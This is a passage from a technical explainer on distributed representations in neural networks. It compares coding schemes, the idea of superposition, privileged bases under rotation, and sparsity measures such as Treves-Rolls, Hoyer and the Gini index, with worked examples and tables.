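because changing red to green has the same effect on the pattern whatever the shape. Hinton and colleagues call such features "microfeatures", one for each active unit. Any subset of them can define a type, so a chimpanzee can have one group of microfeatures in common with all apes and another, overlapping group in common with all pets.

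Weights can be shared as well as units, and in a stronger sense. The sight units in the rose-and-steak memory represent the rose at one moment and the steak at another, but the weights hold both associations all the time. Van Gelder's dissertation takes the essence of distribution to be that a single point in the space of representations stands for many contents at once. The memory's weights meet that definition, but the activation vector for the rose alone does not.

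Sharing alone is a broad criterion. LibreTexts points out that older symbolic models also meet it, since a semantic network may use one node for a feature that many concepts have. Van Gelder himself came to doubt definitions of this type, suggesting in the encyclopedia entry that the essence of distribution might not lie in how items correspond to units. However, researchers can count these correspondences, which makes them useful for measurement.

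### Six codes for sixteen objects

In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to illustrate the range of possible codes, and Olah (2023) reused his examples in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*. Four colours (red, green, blue, yellow) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle, star) make 16 objects, and a layer receives one object at a time. The table lists which units are on for three of the objects under six possible codes.

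| Code | Units in layer | Red circle | Red square | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Ten copies | 160 | 1–10 | 11–20 | 51–60 |
| Two objects per unit | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Colour by shape | 8 | 1, 5 | 1, 6 | 2, 6 |
| Random dense | 20 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 12, 13, 15, 18, 20 | 2, 3, 4, 7, 9, 10, 13, 16, 17, 19, 20 | 1, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 12, 16, 18 |
| Random sparse | 20 | 4, 11, 17 | 2, 11, 14 | 5, 8, 19 |

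In the code with two objects per unit, the two objects that share a unit have nothing in common. Unit 1 is also on for the yellow star, and unit 6 is also on for the blue triangle. In the colour-by-shape code, units 1 to 4 stand for the colours and units 5 to 8 for the shapes. In the dense code, each unit has a probability of one half of being on for each object. In the sparse code, three randomly chosen units are on for each object.

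We can test for equipotentiality by removing a random half of the layer's units and calculating how often the remaining units still identify the object. The percentages below come from counting the ways to choose the surviving units. For the random codes, they are averages over all the codes the procedure could produce.

| Code | Spread | Sharing | Identified from half the units | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
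| Local | 1 | 1 | 50% | No |
| Ten copies | 10 | 1 | over 99.9% | No |
| Two objects per unit | 1 | 2 | 0% | No |
| Colour by shape | 2 | 4 | 24% | Yes |
| Random dense | about 10 | about 8 | 99% | No |
| Random sparse | 3 | 2.4 on average | 69% | No |

Only the last three codes meet the two-part definition of 1986. The code with ten copies uses several units for each object, but none of those units helps represent any other object. In the code whose units each serve two objects, every object has only one unit, so the code can't identify an object without help from elsewhere in the network.

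The random dense code resists damage because it has more than the four on-off units needed to distinguish 16 objects. Any two objects have the same pattern across ten surviving units with probability $2^{-10}$, so each object could be mistaken for an average of $15/1024$, or about 0.015, others. In the sparse code the average is 0.45, partly because one object in ten loses all three of its active units. A dense code with only four units lacks this resistance because its 16 objects use all 16 patterns, and removing any unit leaves only eight.

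### Composition and superposition

It is tempting to arrange such codes on a line from local to distributed. Olah argues that this conceals two separate strategies. The colour-by-shape code uses composition. It represents eight features, with a unit for each, and builds the objects from them. The four-unit dense code uses superposition, in the interpretability sense of the word. It goes back to treating each of the 16 objects as a feature of its own, and fits them into fewer units than there are features. (Olah sets aside a third, trivial sense, in which a code looks distributed only because its features don't line up with the units.)

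Composition and superposition use the same limited set of patterns. A layer of $m$ on-off units has $2^m$ patterns, and $n$ features that can appear in any combination need $2^n$ of them, so $n$ can't exceed $m$. Four units can therefore represent at most four such features. If the features never appear together, each needs only one pattern, and four units can represent up to 16. Olah concludes that generalisation comes with composition and representing more features than there are units comes with superposition, so a distributed code doesn't automatically provide both of these commonly cited benefits.

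The difference also affects what the next layer can do with the code. Suppose an output unit turns on if the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold. Under the local code, it can turn on for exactly the members of any of the $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible sets of objects. Under the four-unit dense code, it can do so for only 1,882 of those sets, or 2.9%. Under the colour-by-shape code, it can select red objects, squares, or red squares, but it can't select red circles and green squares while rejecting red squares and green circles, for the same reason that single letters could not separate *wig* and *leg* from *weg* and *lig*.

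The 20-unit dense code in the table does not have this limitation. Its 16 random patterns are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so an output unit can select any set of objects. The four-unit code is therefore limited by its small number of units, not by how many of them are active. This agrees with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied small networks that pack many features into few dimensions and noted that a code can be fully distributed without superposition. Van Gelder, however, would call the 20-unit code superposed, because each unit helps represent about eight objects.

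A network can also mix the two strategies, in what Thorpe called a semi-distributed code. For example, units A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. The colours share one set of units and the shapes share another. This works because an object has only one colour and one shape, so features that share units never occur in the same object.

A probe can succeed even when a representation isn't compositional. In the local code, a probe with a weight of 1 on each of the four units for red objects detects red perfectly. But the network has no feature for red, only a separate unit for each red object, and nothing it learned about the red circle would carry over to the red square.

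### Polysemantic units and distributed concepts

In the table, "polysemantic" describes a column, the things that one unit responds to, while "distributed" describes a row, the units that represent one concept. Interpretability researchers often describe a network's neurons as polysemantic and its concepts as distributed as if these were the same observation.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which used probes restricted to a few neurons to study language models, distinguishes distributed features from polysemantic neurons and superposition. A neuron is polysemantic if it seems to represent several unrelated concepts, and studying that neuron is enough to show it. A feature is distributed if its direction in activation space involves more than one neuron, and studying that feature is enough to show it. Superposition is a claim about a whole layer, and proving it requires finding more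 features than the layer has neurons.

The same paper gives an example of polysemantic neurons without distributed features. In the example, each of 100 neurons responds to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The neurons are polysemantic, and together they represent 200 features, but each feature has only one neuron. The network can still tell the features apart if another part of it represents whether the text is code or fiction. The ten-copies code is the reverse case, because it spreads each object over ten units, but each unit responds to only one object.

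The Python example conflicts with *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which calls superposition a subtype of distributed representation. But the two are consistent if each feature's representation includes the signal for "code" or "fiction", a reading that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* allows. Under that reading, each feature is a pattern over two places in the network. So whether the features count as distributed depends on which units the researcher includes.

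A shared unit is polysemantic only if the things it responds to have no obvious property in common, as with a neuron that responds to dice and poetry. The red unit in the colour-by-shape code is on for four objects, but they are all red, so it isn't polysemantic. The same goes for a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, which are all cutlery. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* acknowledges that this boundary is subjective, because nobody has defined what it means for two things to share a meaning.

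Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a network with no more features than units will still have polysemantic neurons if its feature directions are not aligned with the neurons. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from this misalignment and how much from superposition. Judgments about what a neuron responds to are also uncertain. In an experiment cited by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs that gave the strongest response and found coherent themes about as often for random directions as for neurons.

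### Kind or degree

Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described two extremes, one neuron per concept and a fully distributed, "holographic" code, which suggests a range of codes between them. Hinton and colleagues also suggest this when they admit that spreading activation can make a local code look distributed. If each unit in the local code for the four animals half-activates the unit for the most similar animal, the cat becomes (1, 0.5, 0, 0), the dog (0.5, 1, 0, 0), the trout (0, 0, 1, 0.5) and the shark (0, 0, 0.5, 1). Every animal is now a pattern over two units and every unit helps represent two animals, so the code formally meets the 1986 definition, although its designer gave each animal its own unit.

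Supporters of local codes nevertheless think that local and distributed codes differ in kind rather than degree. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (Page, 2017) calls a model localist with respect to, say, faces if every familiar face has at least one unit that responds maximally to it and that maximal response serves to indicate that face. Page designed the definition to make "semi-distributed" as meaningless as "semi-pregnant". It allows units to respond weakly to similar faces and allows several copies of a unit. By this standard, the animal code with spreading activation and the ten-copies code are both local.

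Page used the definition to reinterpret an influential experiment on monkeys. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) recorded 14 neurons that responded to faces. They estimated that $N$ such neurons could distinguish about $3 \times 2^{0.4N}$ faces with 50% accuracy, which is 12 faces for five neurons and 84 for twelve. They took this exponential growth as strong evidence of a distributed code. Page objected that a neuron that responds most strongly to one face also responds, more weakly, to similar faces, so its response carries information about faces it doesn't represent. He simulated a face-recognition network that was localist by design, and it reproduced the pattern in the recordings. Exponential growth is therefore not evidence against a local code in monkeys, though the simulation doesn't show that they have one.

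Units can easily meet the requirement of a maximal response by chance. If 100 units have random graded responses to the 16 coloured shapes, each unit will respond most strongly to one object, and there is about a 97.5% chance that every object produces the maximal response in at least one unit. Page's definition therefore depends on its other requirement, that the maximal response indicates the object. Recordings of the unit's activity can't establish this, because it is a claim about how the rest of the network uses the unit.

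Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* treats local codes as special cases of tensor products, which he introduced. This suggests a continuum between local and distributed codes. Suppose the patterns for two roles are $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$ each role has its own unit, at 45° each is spread equally over both, and recovery is exact at every angle in between. At 5° both units are active for each role, so the spread is 2, but one unit has 99.2% of the squared activity. A count of active units goes from 1 to 2 as soon as the angle leaves zero, while a measure weighted by the size of the activity changes gradually.

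Networks may not use every code between local and distributed, even though the possible codes form a continuum. *A phase transition between localist and distributed representation* (2000) analysed a network in which units compete by inhibiting one another. As the range of the inhibitory connections changed smoothly, the network switched from a local to a distributed code, which the paper describes as a phase transition. Other types of network may behave differently.

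Local and distributed networks also learn new concepts differently. Adding a concept to a local network requires deciding when to give it a unit, then finding a spare one with suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues calculate that if each of a million units connects at random to 10,000 others, the probability that at least one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. A distributed network can split one concept into two by slightly changing many weights, so there is no definite point at which the new concept begins.

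A concept either has a dedicated unit or it doesn't, but telling which requires knowing how the rest of the network uses the unit. Spread and sharing are matters of degree, and researchers can measure them from activity alone.

### Which property each measure tracks

The number of units active for one input tracks spread, while the number of inputs that activate one unit tracks sharing. The number of active units and the fraction of the layer they make up can rank codes in opposite orders. The ten-copies code has ten active units and the colour-by-shape code has two, but these are 6% and 25% of their layers.

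Selectivity measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one thing than to others, so it tracks how much the unit is shared between things. Every unit in the ten-copies code is perfectly selective, and its selectivity would be the same without the other nine copies.

A probe restricted to a few units finds the smallest group from which a classifier can read a concept. This minimum applies only to that classifier and can be far smaller than the number of units that represent the concept. In the ten-copies code, for example, ten units represent each object, but the classifier needs only one of them. The probe looks for the best group, whereas equipotentiality concerns whether *any* group of a given size is enough.

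Ablation shows which units the network relies on, and this depends on how other units read the code as well as on the code itself. If an output unit turns on when any of the ten copies is active, a researcher has to remove all ten to turn it off, but if it needs all ten to be active, removing one is enough.

Superposition measures describe sharing across a whole layer. Shi and colleagues divide the number of features a decoder can recover by the number of dimensions in the layer, which requires specifying the type of decoder and how much error is allowed. If the 16 objects are the features and the decoder can use any rule, the ten-copies code has 0.1 features per unit and the four-unit dense code has 4.

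None of these measures tests for composition. A layer can have the same spread and sharing whether its patterns combine colours with shapes or its designer assigned them at random. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare the differences between patterns, checking whether a change from red to green alters the pattern for a circle in the same way as the pattern for a square.

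## How distributedness depends on the choice of units

Spread and sharing are counts over a network's units. An activation vector is a point in a space, and the units are only one possible set of axes for describing it. A concept that involves many units may need only one coordinate on a rotated set of axes.

### The rotation argument

The argument starts from the claim that networks represent concepts linearly, meaning that a concept is a direction in activation space and is present more strongly the further the activation vector extends in that direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $x$ is the activation vector, the concept's strength is $v \cdot x = \sum_i v_i x_i$. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) traces this view back to word embeddings. In those models, subtracting the vector for *man*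 from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives roughly the vector for *queen*.

Whether a concept is local or distributed depends on the basis, because any direction can serve as an axis. If the concept's direction is the unit vector $v$, we can make $v$ the first axis and add other unit vectors, at right angles to it and to one another, until there are as many axes as units. With these axes as the rows of a matrix $Q$, the new coordinates of an activation vector $x$ are $y = Qx$, and the first of them is $v \cdot x$. This change of axes is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so it preserves all lengths, distances and angles. If $v$ has equal components on 1,000 units, each $1/\sqrt{1000}$ (about 0.03), it has a component of 1 on the first new axis and 0 on the other 999.

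Two units are enough for an example. Let the pattern for a dog be $(1, 1)$ and the pattern for a cat be $(-1, 1)$, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$y_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The dog becomes $(\sqrt 2, 0)$ and the cat $(0, \sqrt 2)$. Each animal was represented on both units before and now has its own axis, but the distance between them is still 2. An output unit with weights $(1, 1)$ on the original units receives 2 from the dog and 0 from the cat, and it receives the same inputs with weights $(\sqrt 2, 0)$ on the new coordinates.

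A rotation can't always give every concept its own axis. With only two axes, for example, three concepts can't each have one. If the third concept has the direction $(0, 1)$, it needs one unit in the original basis but both axes in the new one. Interpretability researchers often replace the basis with a larger set of directions, such as SAE features. Some concepts also need more than one direction. De Varda and colleagues mention the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. A circle spans a plane, so it needs at least two axes in any basis.

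Paul Smolensky analysed the two kinds of description in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", his 1986 chapter in the volumes by Rumelhart and McClelland. In neural coordinates, each number is the activation of one unit. In conceptual coordinates, each number is the strength of one concept's pattern. The patterns need not be at right angles, so the change of coordinates can be more general than a rotation. If a network is linear, the two descriptions work in the same way. Suppose the next activation vector is $x' = Wx$ and the conceptual coordinates are $c = Px$, where $P$ is an invertible matrix. Then

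$$c' = P W P^{-1} c,$$

so the concepts interact through a matrix of weights, just as the units do. The equivalence fails when the units are nonlinear, which is the main reply to the rotation argument.

### Where the architecture fixes the axes

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. ReLU, a common one, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. In the original units, ReLU leaves the dog at $(1, 1)$ and changes the cat from $(-1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$. In the rotated coordinates, it changes neither animal, because neither has a negative coordinate. The two results differ by more than a rotation, because rotating $(0, 1)$ by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$, whereas the rotated cat stays at $(0, 1.41)$. ReLU therefore computes a different function in each basis.

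Arora and colleagues call a basis *privileged* if the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes by applying operations that a rotation would alter. The neurons of an MLP layer form such a basis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists two changes of coordinates that are still possible in a ReLU layer: reordering the neurons, and multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive constant while adjusting its outgoing weights to match. Neither changes how many neurons a concept involves.

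The residual stream of a transformer is different, because each block reads from it and writes to it through matrices. Let $R$ be any rotation of the stream. Replace every reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$ and every writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with $R\,W_{\text{out}}$. The blocks then receive

$$W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}(Rx) = W_{\text{in}}x,$$

so every neuron has the same activation as before and the model gives the same output. The normalisation step between the stream and the blocks need not prevent this. As *ARO* (2026) explains, a common version called RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation leaves unchanged. In practice the step often also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned constant, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists these constants among the things that can break the symmetry. McCann absorbs them into the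 neighbouring weights before rotating.

The choice between these coordinates can greatly change a count. Arora and colleagues looked for the components that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about 100 times fewer MLP neurons than coordinates of the MLP's output, which lie along the axes of the residual stream. They suggest this is because only the neurons form a privileged basis. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotating the basis, because the layer has more neurons than output coordinates.

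### Rotating a layer of an image network

An early experiment suggested that the neuron basis wasn't special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked at the images that most strongly activated single units in two networks, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on photographs. They then did the same for random directions, choosing the images whose activation vectors $x$ gave the largest values of $v \cdot x$ for a random vector $v$. For both units and random directions, the top images shared obvious features, such as a rounded stroke at the top of a digit. They concluded that random directions were as meaningful as units, but they judged the images by eye and looked only at those with the strongest responses.

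Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this visual judgment with a count. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, ranging from colours to whole scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the regions $M$ where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the regions $L$ that showed a given concept. A unit counted as a detector for the concept if

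$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|} > 0.04,$$

where IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the two sets of regions share divided by the area that they cover together. A unit that passed for several concepts kept only the best match. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the output of a 256-unit layer in AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise places. After the rotation, 80% fewer concepts had a unit that detected them. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotations did not reduce the network's accuracy, because the next layer can undo them. If $x$ is the layer's output, $Q$ is the rotation and $g$ is the rest of the network, then $g(Q^{\top}Qx) = g(x)$.

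Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations. They retrained AlexNet's top layers from scratch and reached 51.9% accuracy without the rotation and 51.7% with it. They repeated the detector count on two more versions of AlexNet, with ten random rotations each, and the count fell in both. These results show that training had aligned concepts with units far more closely than chance would, although the count covers only labelled concepts.

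The longer study also gives a reason for the earlier result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction matched the concept less well over the whole dataset. A direction's strongest responses can therefore make it look like a good detector even if its other responses match the concept poorly.

Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's output after the nonlinearity, so their result doesn't show that the nonlinearity would work equally well along any axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the weighted sums that enter the nonlinearity. They did this in the first layer of an image network with 92% accuracy, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then repeated the procedure for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not restore the network's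 accuracy, and its error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had had random weights.

Different networks can have different privileged bases, however. Brown and colleagues also matched neurons between networks that started from different random weights. Except in the narrowest networks, the matched neurons were less correlated after training than before.

### Unexpected axes in the residual stream

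If nothing in a transformer favors particular axes of its residual stream, a feature should contribute only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its size to each of the $d$ coordinates. But Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers had values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had extreme values at some point in the test text.

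To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, which is high if a few values lie far from the rest:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^4}{\Big(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2\Big)^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the coordinates. A vector that points in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, whereas a vector with a single 1 and 99 zeros has a kurtosis of 98. The model's activations scored far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated them at random.

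Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. They replaced the model's normalisation step with one that a rotation doesn't affect, and the extreme values remained. Rotating all the weights of the new model barely changed its performance, so rounding errors were an unlikely cause. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models learned just as well even though the kurtosis of the stream stayed near 3, so a transformer doesn't need privileged axes in its residual stream to work well.

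The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights during training. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so its step is the same whichever axes describe the weights. Adam rescales the change to each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, this makes all the changes equally large, so a gradient of $(1, 0.1)$ produces a step along the diagonal. With the axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes about $(0.78, -0.64)$ and Adam steps along $(1, -1)$, which is the first axis in the original coordinates.

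In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested whether Adam was responsible, which Elhage and colleagues had not proved. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same performance. The experiment is strong evidence that Adam was the cause in a small model, but a coordinate with extreme values need not represent a concept.

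In November 2026, De Varda and colleagues tested whether the axes carry meaning in 12 language models. For each unit in one model, they found the best-correlated residual-stream axis in another model on some sentences, and then measured the correlation on different sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. They also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a word is pleasant, slightly better on average than rotated axes. But a rotation optimised for the task did much better than the original axes in every comparison.

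De Varda and colleagues call the residual stream's axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available. Across smaller models of five sizes, the axes' average advantage over a random rotation was 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end. This suggests that most of the advantage comes from training. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) does not predict this result, since it expects privileged axes inside the MLP and attention blocks but not in the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest that some coordinates of the stream may inherit their meaning from a few MLP neurons that write strongly to them.

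McCann's tests don't rule out the weak agreement that de Varda and colleagues found by matching axes one at a time, although he seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He compared nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m, each trained from different random weights, and looked for the rotation that best mapped one copy's residual stream onto another's. These rotations looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was within 0.1% of the $\sqrt{2d}$ expected of random rotations, which is 32 for the model's 512 coordinates. But shuffling the axes gives almost the same distance: if all but one of the 512 axes change places, it is $\sqrt{2 \times 511}$, or 31.97. The rotations also had the eigenvalues expected of random ones, but eigenvalues don't show how thoroughly a rotation mixes the axes.

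### Dimensionality is not spread

Some measures give the same result in every rotated basis, which may seem to avoid the problem. Two common examples count how many dimensions a layer's activity occupies. Both start from the covariance matrix $C$, which records how much each unit's activation varies over many inputs and how much each pair of units varies together. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ of $C$ are the amounts of variation along its principal directions. The participation ratio is

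$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

and one version of the effective rank is

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

If $k$ directions have equal variation and the rest have none, both measures equal $k$. A rotation turns $C$ into $QCQ^{\top}$, which has the same eigenvalues, so neither measure changes.

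For that reason, neither can measure how many units a concept involves. If all 100 units in a layer have the same activation, equal to the brightness of a picture, the activity varies along only one direction. Both measures then give 1, although brightness involves every unit. A local code for 100 equally common objects, with one unit per object (a one-hot code), has a covariance matrix with 99 eigenvalues of 0.01 and one of 0, because the total activation is always 1. Both measures give 99, although each object involves only one unit.

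Rotating the two codes changes the number of active units but not the dimensionality:

| Code over 100 units | Units active for one input | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness on every unit | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness, rotated onto one axis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-hot code for 100 objects | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| One-hot code, rotated at random | 100 | 99 | 99 |

Whether the participation ratio is low or high, a concept could therefore be represented by one unit or by all of them. Representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by the distances between their activation vectors, has the same limitation if it uses straight-line distances, because these are the same for the one-hot code and its rotated version.

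## Measuring how many units are active

The simplest measures of distributedness use only activation values. They require no labels and no intervention in the network, so researchers can apply the same formula to a language model and to a monkey's visual cortex. Most describe how *sparse* a code is. A code is sparse if a small share of the units accounts for most of the activity.

### Six measures on the same eight units

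Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the absolute values of the activations of $n$ units on one input. The table gives six common measures and their values for two extreme cases: a one-hot vector, in which only one unit is active, and a uniform vector, in which every unit has the same activation.

| Measure | Formula | One-hot | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of units with $r_i \neq 0$ | 1 | $n$ |
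| L1 | $\sum_i r_i$ | the one activation | $n$ times the shared activation |
| Treves–Rolls sparseness $a$ | $\big(\tfrac1n\sum_i r_i\big)^2 \big/ \tfrac1n\sum_i r_i^2$ | $1/n$ | 1 |
| Hoyer sparsity | $\Big(\sqrt n - \sum_i r_i \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}\Big) \big/ (\sqrt n - 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Gini index | $1 - 2\sum_k \dfrac{r_{(k)}}{\sum_i r_i}\cdot\dfrac{n-k+\frac12}{n}$ | $1 - 1/n$ | 0 |
| Normalised entropy | $-\tfrac{1}{\ln n}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, with $p_i = r_i/\sum_j r_j$ | 0 | 1 |

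L0 counts the active units and L1 adds up their activity. Treves–Rolls sparseness, named after the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, divides the square of the mean activation by the mean of the squares. Despite its name, it is *low* when the code is sparse. The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures how unequally people share wealth. In its formula, $r_{(1)}$ is the smallest activation and $r_{(n)}$ the largest. Normalised entropy treats each unit's share of the total activity as a probability.

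Here are all six measures for four vectors of eight units:

| Activations | L0 | L1 | Treves–Rolls | Hoyer | Gini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.774 | 0.75 | 0.333 |
| (5, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 8 | 0.286 | 0.720 | 0.688 | 0.516 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

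If $k$ of the $n$ units are on and all have the same activation, then $a = k/n$, so $na$ works as an effective number of active units. For the four vectors it is 1, 2, 2.3 and 8. The third vector's value is well below its four active units because one of them has most of the activity. The effective number never exceeds L0.

Every measure except L1 puts these four vectors in the same order, but the order can differ for other vectors. For example, Treves–Rolls sparseness is 0.25 for (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and 0.219 for (21, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so it ranks the second vector as sparser, even though all eight of its units are active. L0 (8 for the second vector against 2 for the first), the Gini index (0.625 against 0.75) and normalised entropy (0.504 against 0.333) all rank the second vector as less sparse. The rankings differ because Treves–Rolls sparseness squares the activations, which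 gives the single large value more influence than the seven small ones.

Hoyer sparsity and Treves–Rolls sparseness always rank layers of the same size in the same order, from least to most sparse, because Hoyer sparsity equals $\sqrt n\,(1-\sqrt a)/(\sqrt n - 1)$. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed the PQ Index for a network's weights. With the paper's settings, $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, the index equals $1-\sqrt a$, so it gives the same order too. Agreement among these three measures is therefore no more evidence than any one of them alone.

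Papers also report "sparseness" on different scales. Some report $a$. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* uses $1 - a$, so that sparser codes score higher. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser use Vinje and Gallant's version, $S = (1-a)/(1-1/n)$, which equals 1 for a one-hot vector. The vector (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.25, 0.75 and 0.857 on these three scales.

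### When the L1 norm is informative

L1 is 8 for all four vectors because one unit with an activation of 8 adds as much to the total as eight units with an activation of 1. L1 also changes with the scale of the activations, so doubling them all doubles L1, although the same units are active in the same proportions.

L1 becomes more useful if no activation can exceed 1. Eight units can then total 8 only if all of them are fully on, which rules out the first three vectors. More generally, L1 can't exceed the number of active units, and it equals that number when units are either on or off. But a low L1 doesn't mean that few units are active, since eight units at 0.125 have the same total as one unit at 1.

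Jitsev and von der Malsburg (2009), in *Experience-driven formation of parts-based representations in a model of layered visual memory*, built a face-recognition network with bounded units of this kind. Its lower layer has groups of 20 units that inhibit one another. When a group receives no outside input and the inhibition is weak, any subset of its units can stay active, each at a level of 0.5. The inhibition then strengthens until only one unit remains active. In this simplified case, L1 is exactly half the number of active units, so it can fall from 10 to 0.5 during the competition.

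L1 is also convenient for training. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out that L0 doesn't show which small change would make a vector sparser, because it stays the same until an activation reaches exactly zero. L1 changes smoothly, and adding it to the training objective pushes activations towards zero. Without some limit on scale, though, a network can also reduce L1 by shrinking all its activations and enlarging the weights applied to them.

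### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

Hurley and Rickard compared 15 measures by six criteria, four of which come from the study of inequality in wealth. In terms of units and activations, the criteria are:

- **Robin Hood:** moving activity from a more active unit to a less active one, without reversing their order, makes a vector less sparse.
- **Scaling:** multiplying every activation by the same positive number changes nothing.
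- **Rising Tide:** adding the same positive amount to every activation makes a vector less sparse, unless all the activations were already equal.
- **Cloning:** joining a vector to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** once one unit is active enough, making it still more active makes the vector sparser.
- **Babies:** adding a silent unit makes a vector sparser.

Of the 15 measures, Hurley and Rickard found that only the Gini index met all six. Hoyer sparsity failed only Cloning. They did not include Treves–Rolls sparseness, but a little algebra shows that it meets all six as well if lower values of $a$ count as sparser. Let $m$ be the mean activation and $s^2$ the variance. Then

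$$a = \frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}.$$

A Robin Hood transfer lowers $s^2$ without changing $m$, so $a$ rises. Scaling multiplies $m^2$ and $s^2$ by the same factor, which cancels in $a$. Adding a constant raises only $m$, so $a$ rises again, and cloning changes neither $m$ nor $s^2$. Hurley and Rickard proved that any measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling also meets Bill Gates, and that any measure that meets those two and Cloning also meets Babies, so $a$ meets the remaining two criteria as well. This agrees with the proof by Diao and colleagues that the PQ Index meets all six.

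| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (as the number of zeros) | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| L1 (lower is sparser) | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Treves–Rolls | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Normalised entropy | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

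(Hoyer sparsity and normalised entropy already give a one-hot vector their most extreme score, so in that one case adding a silent unit has no effect.)

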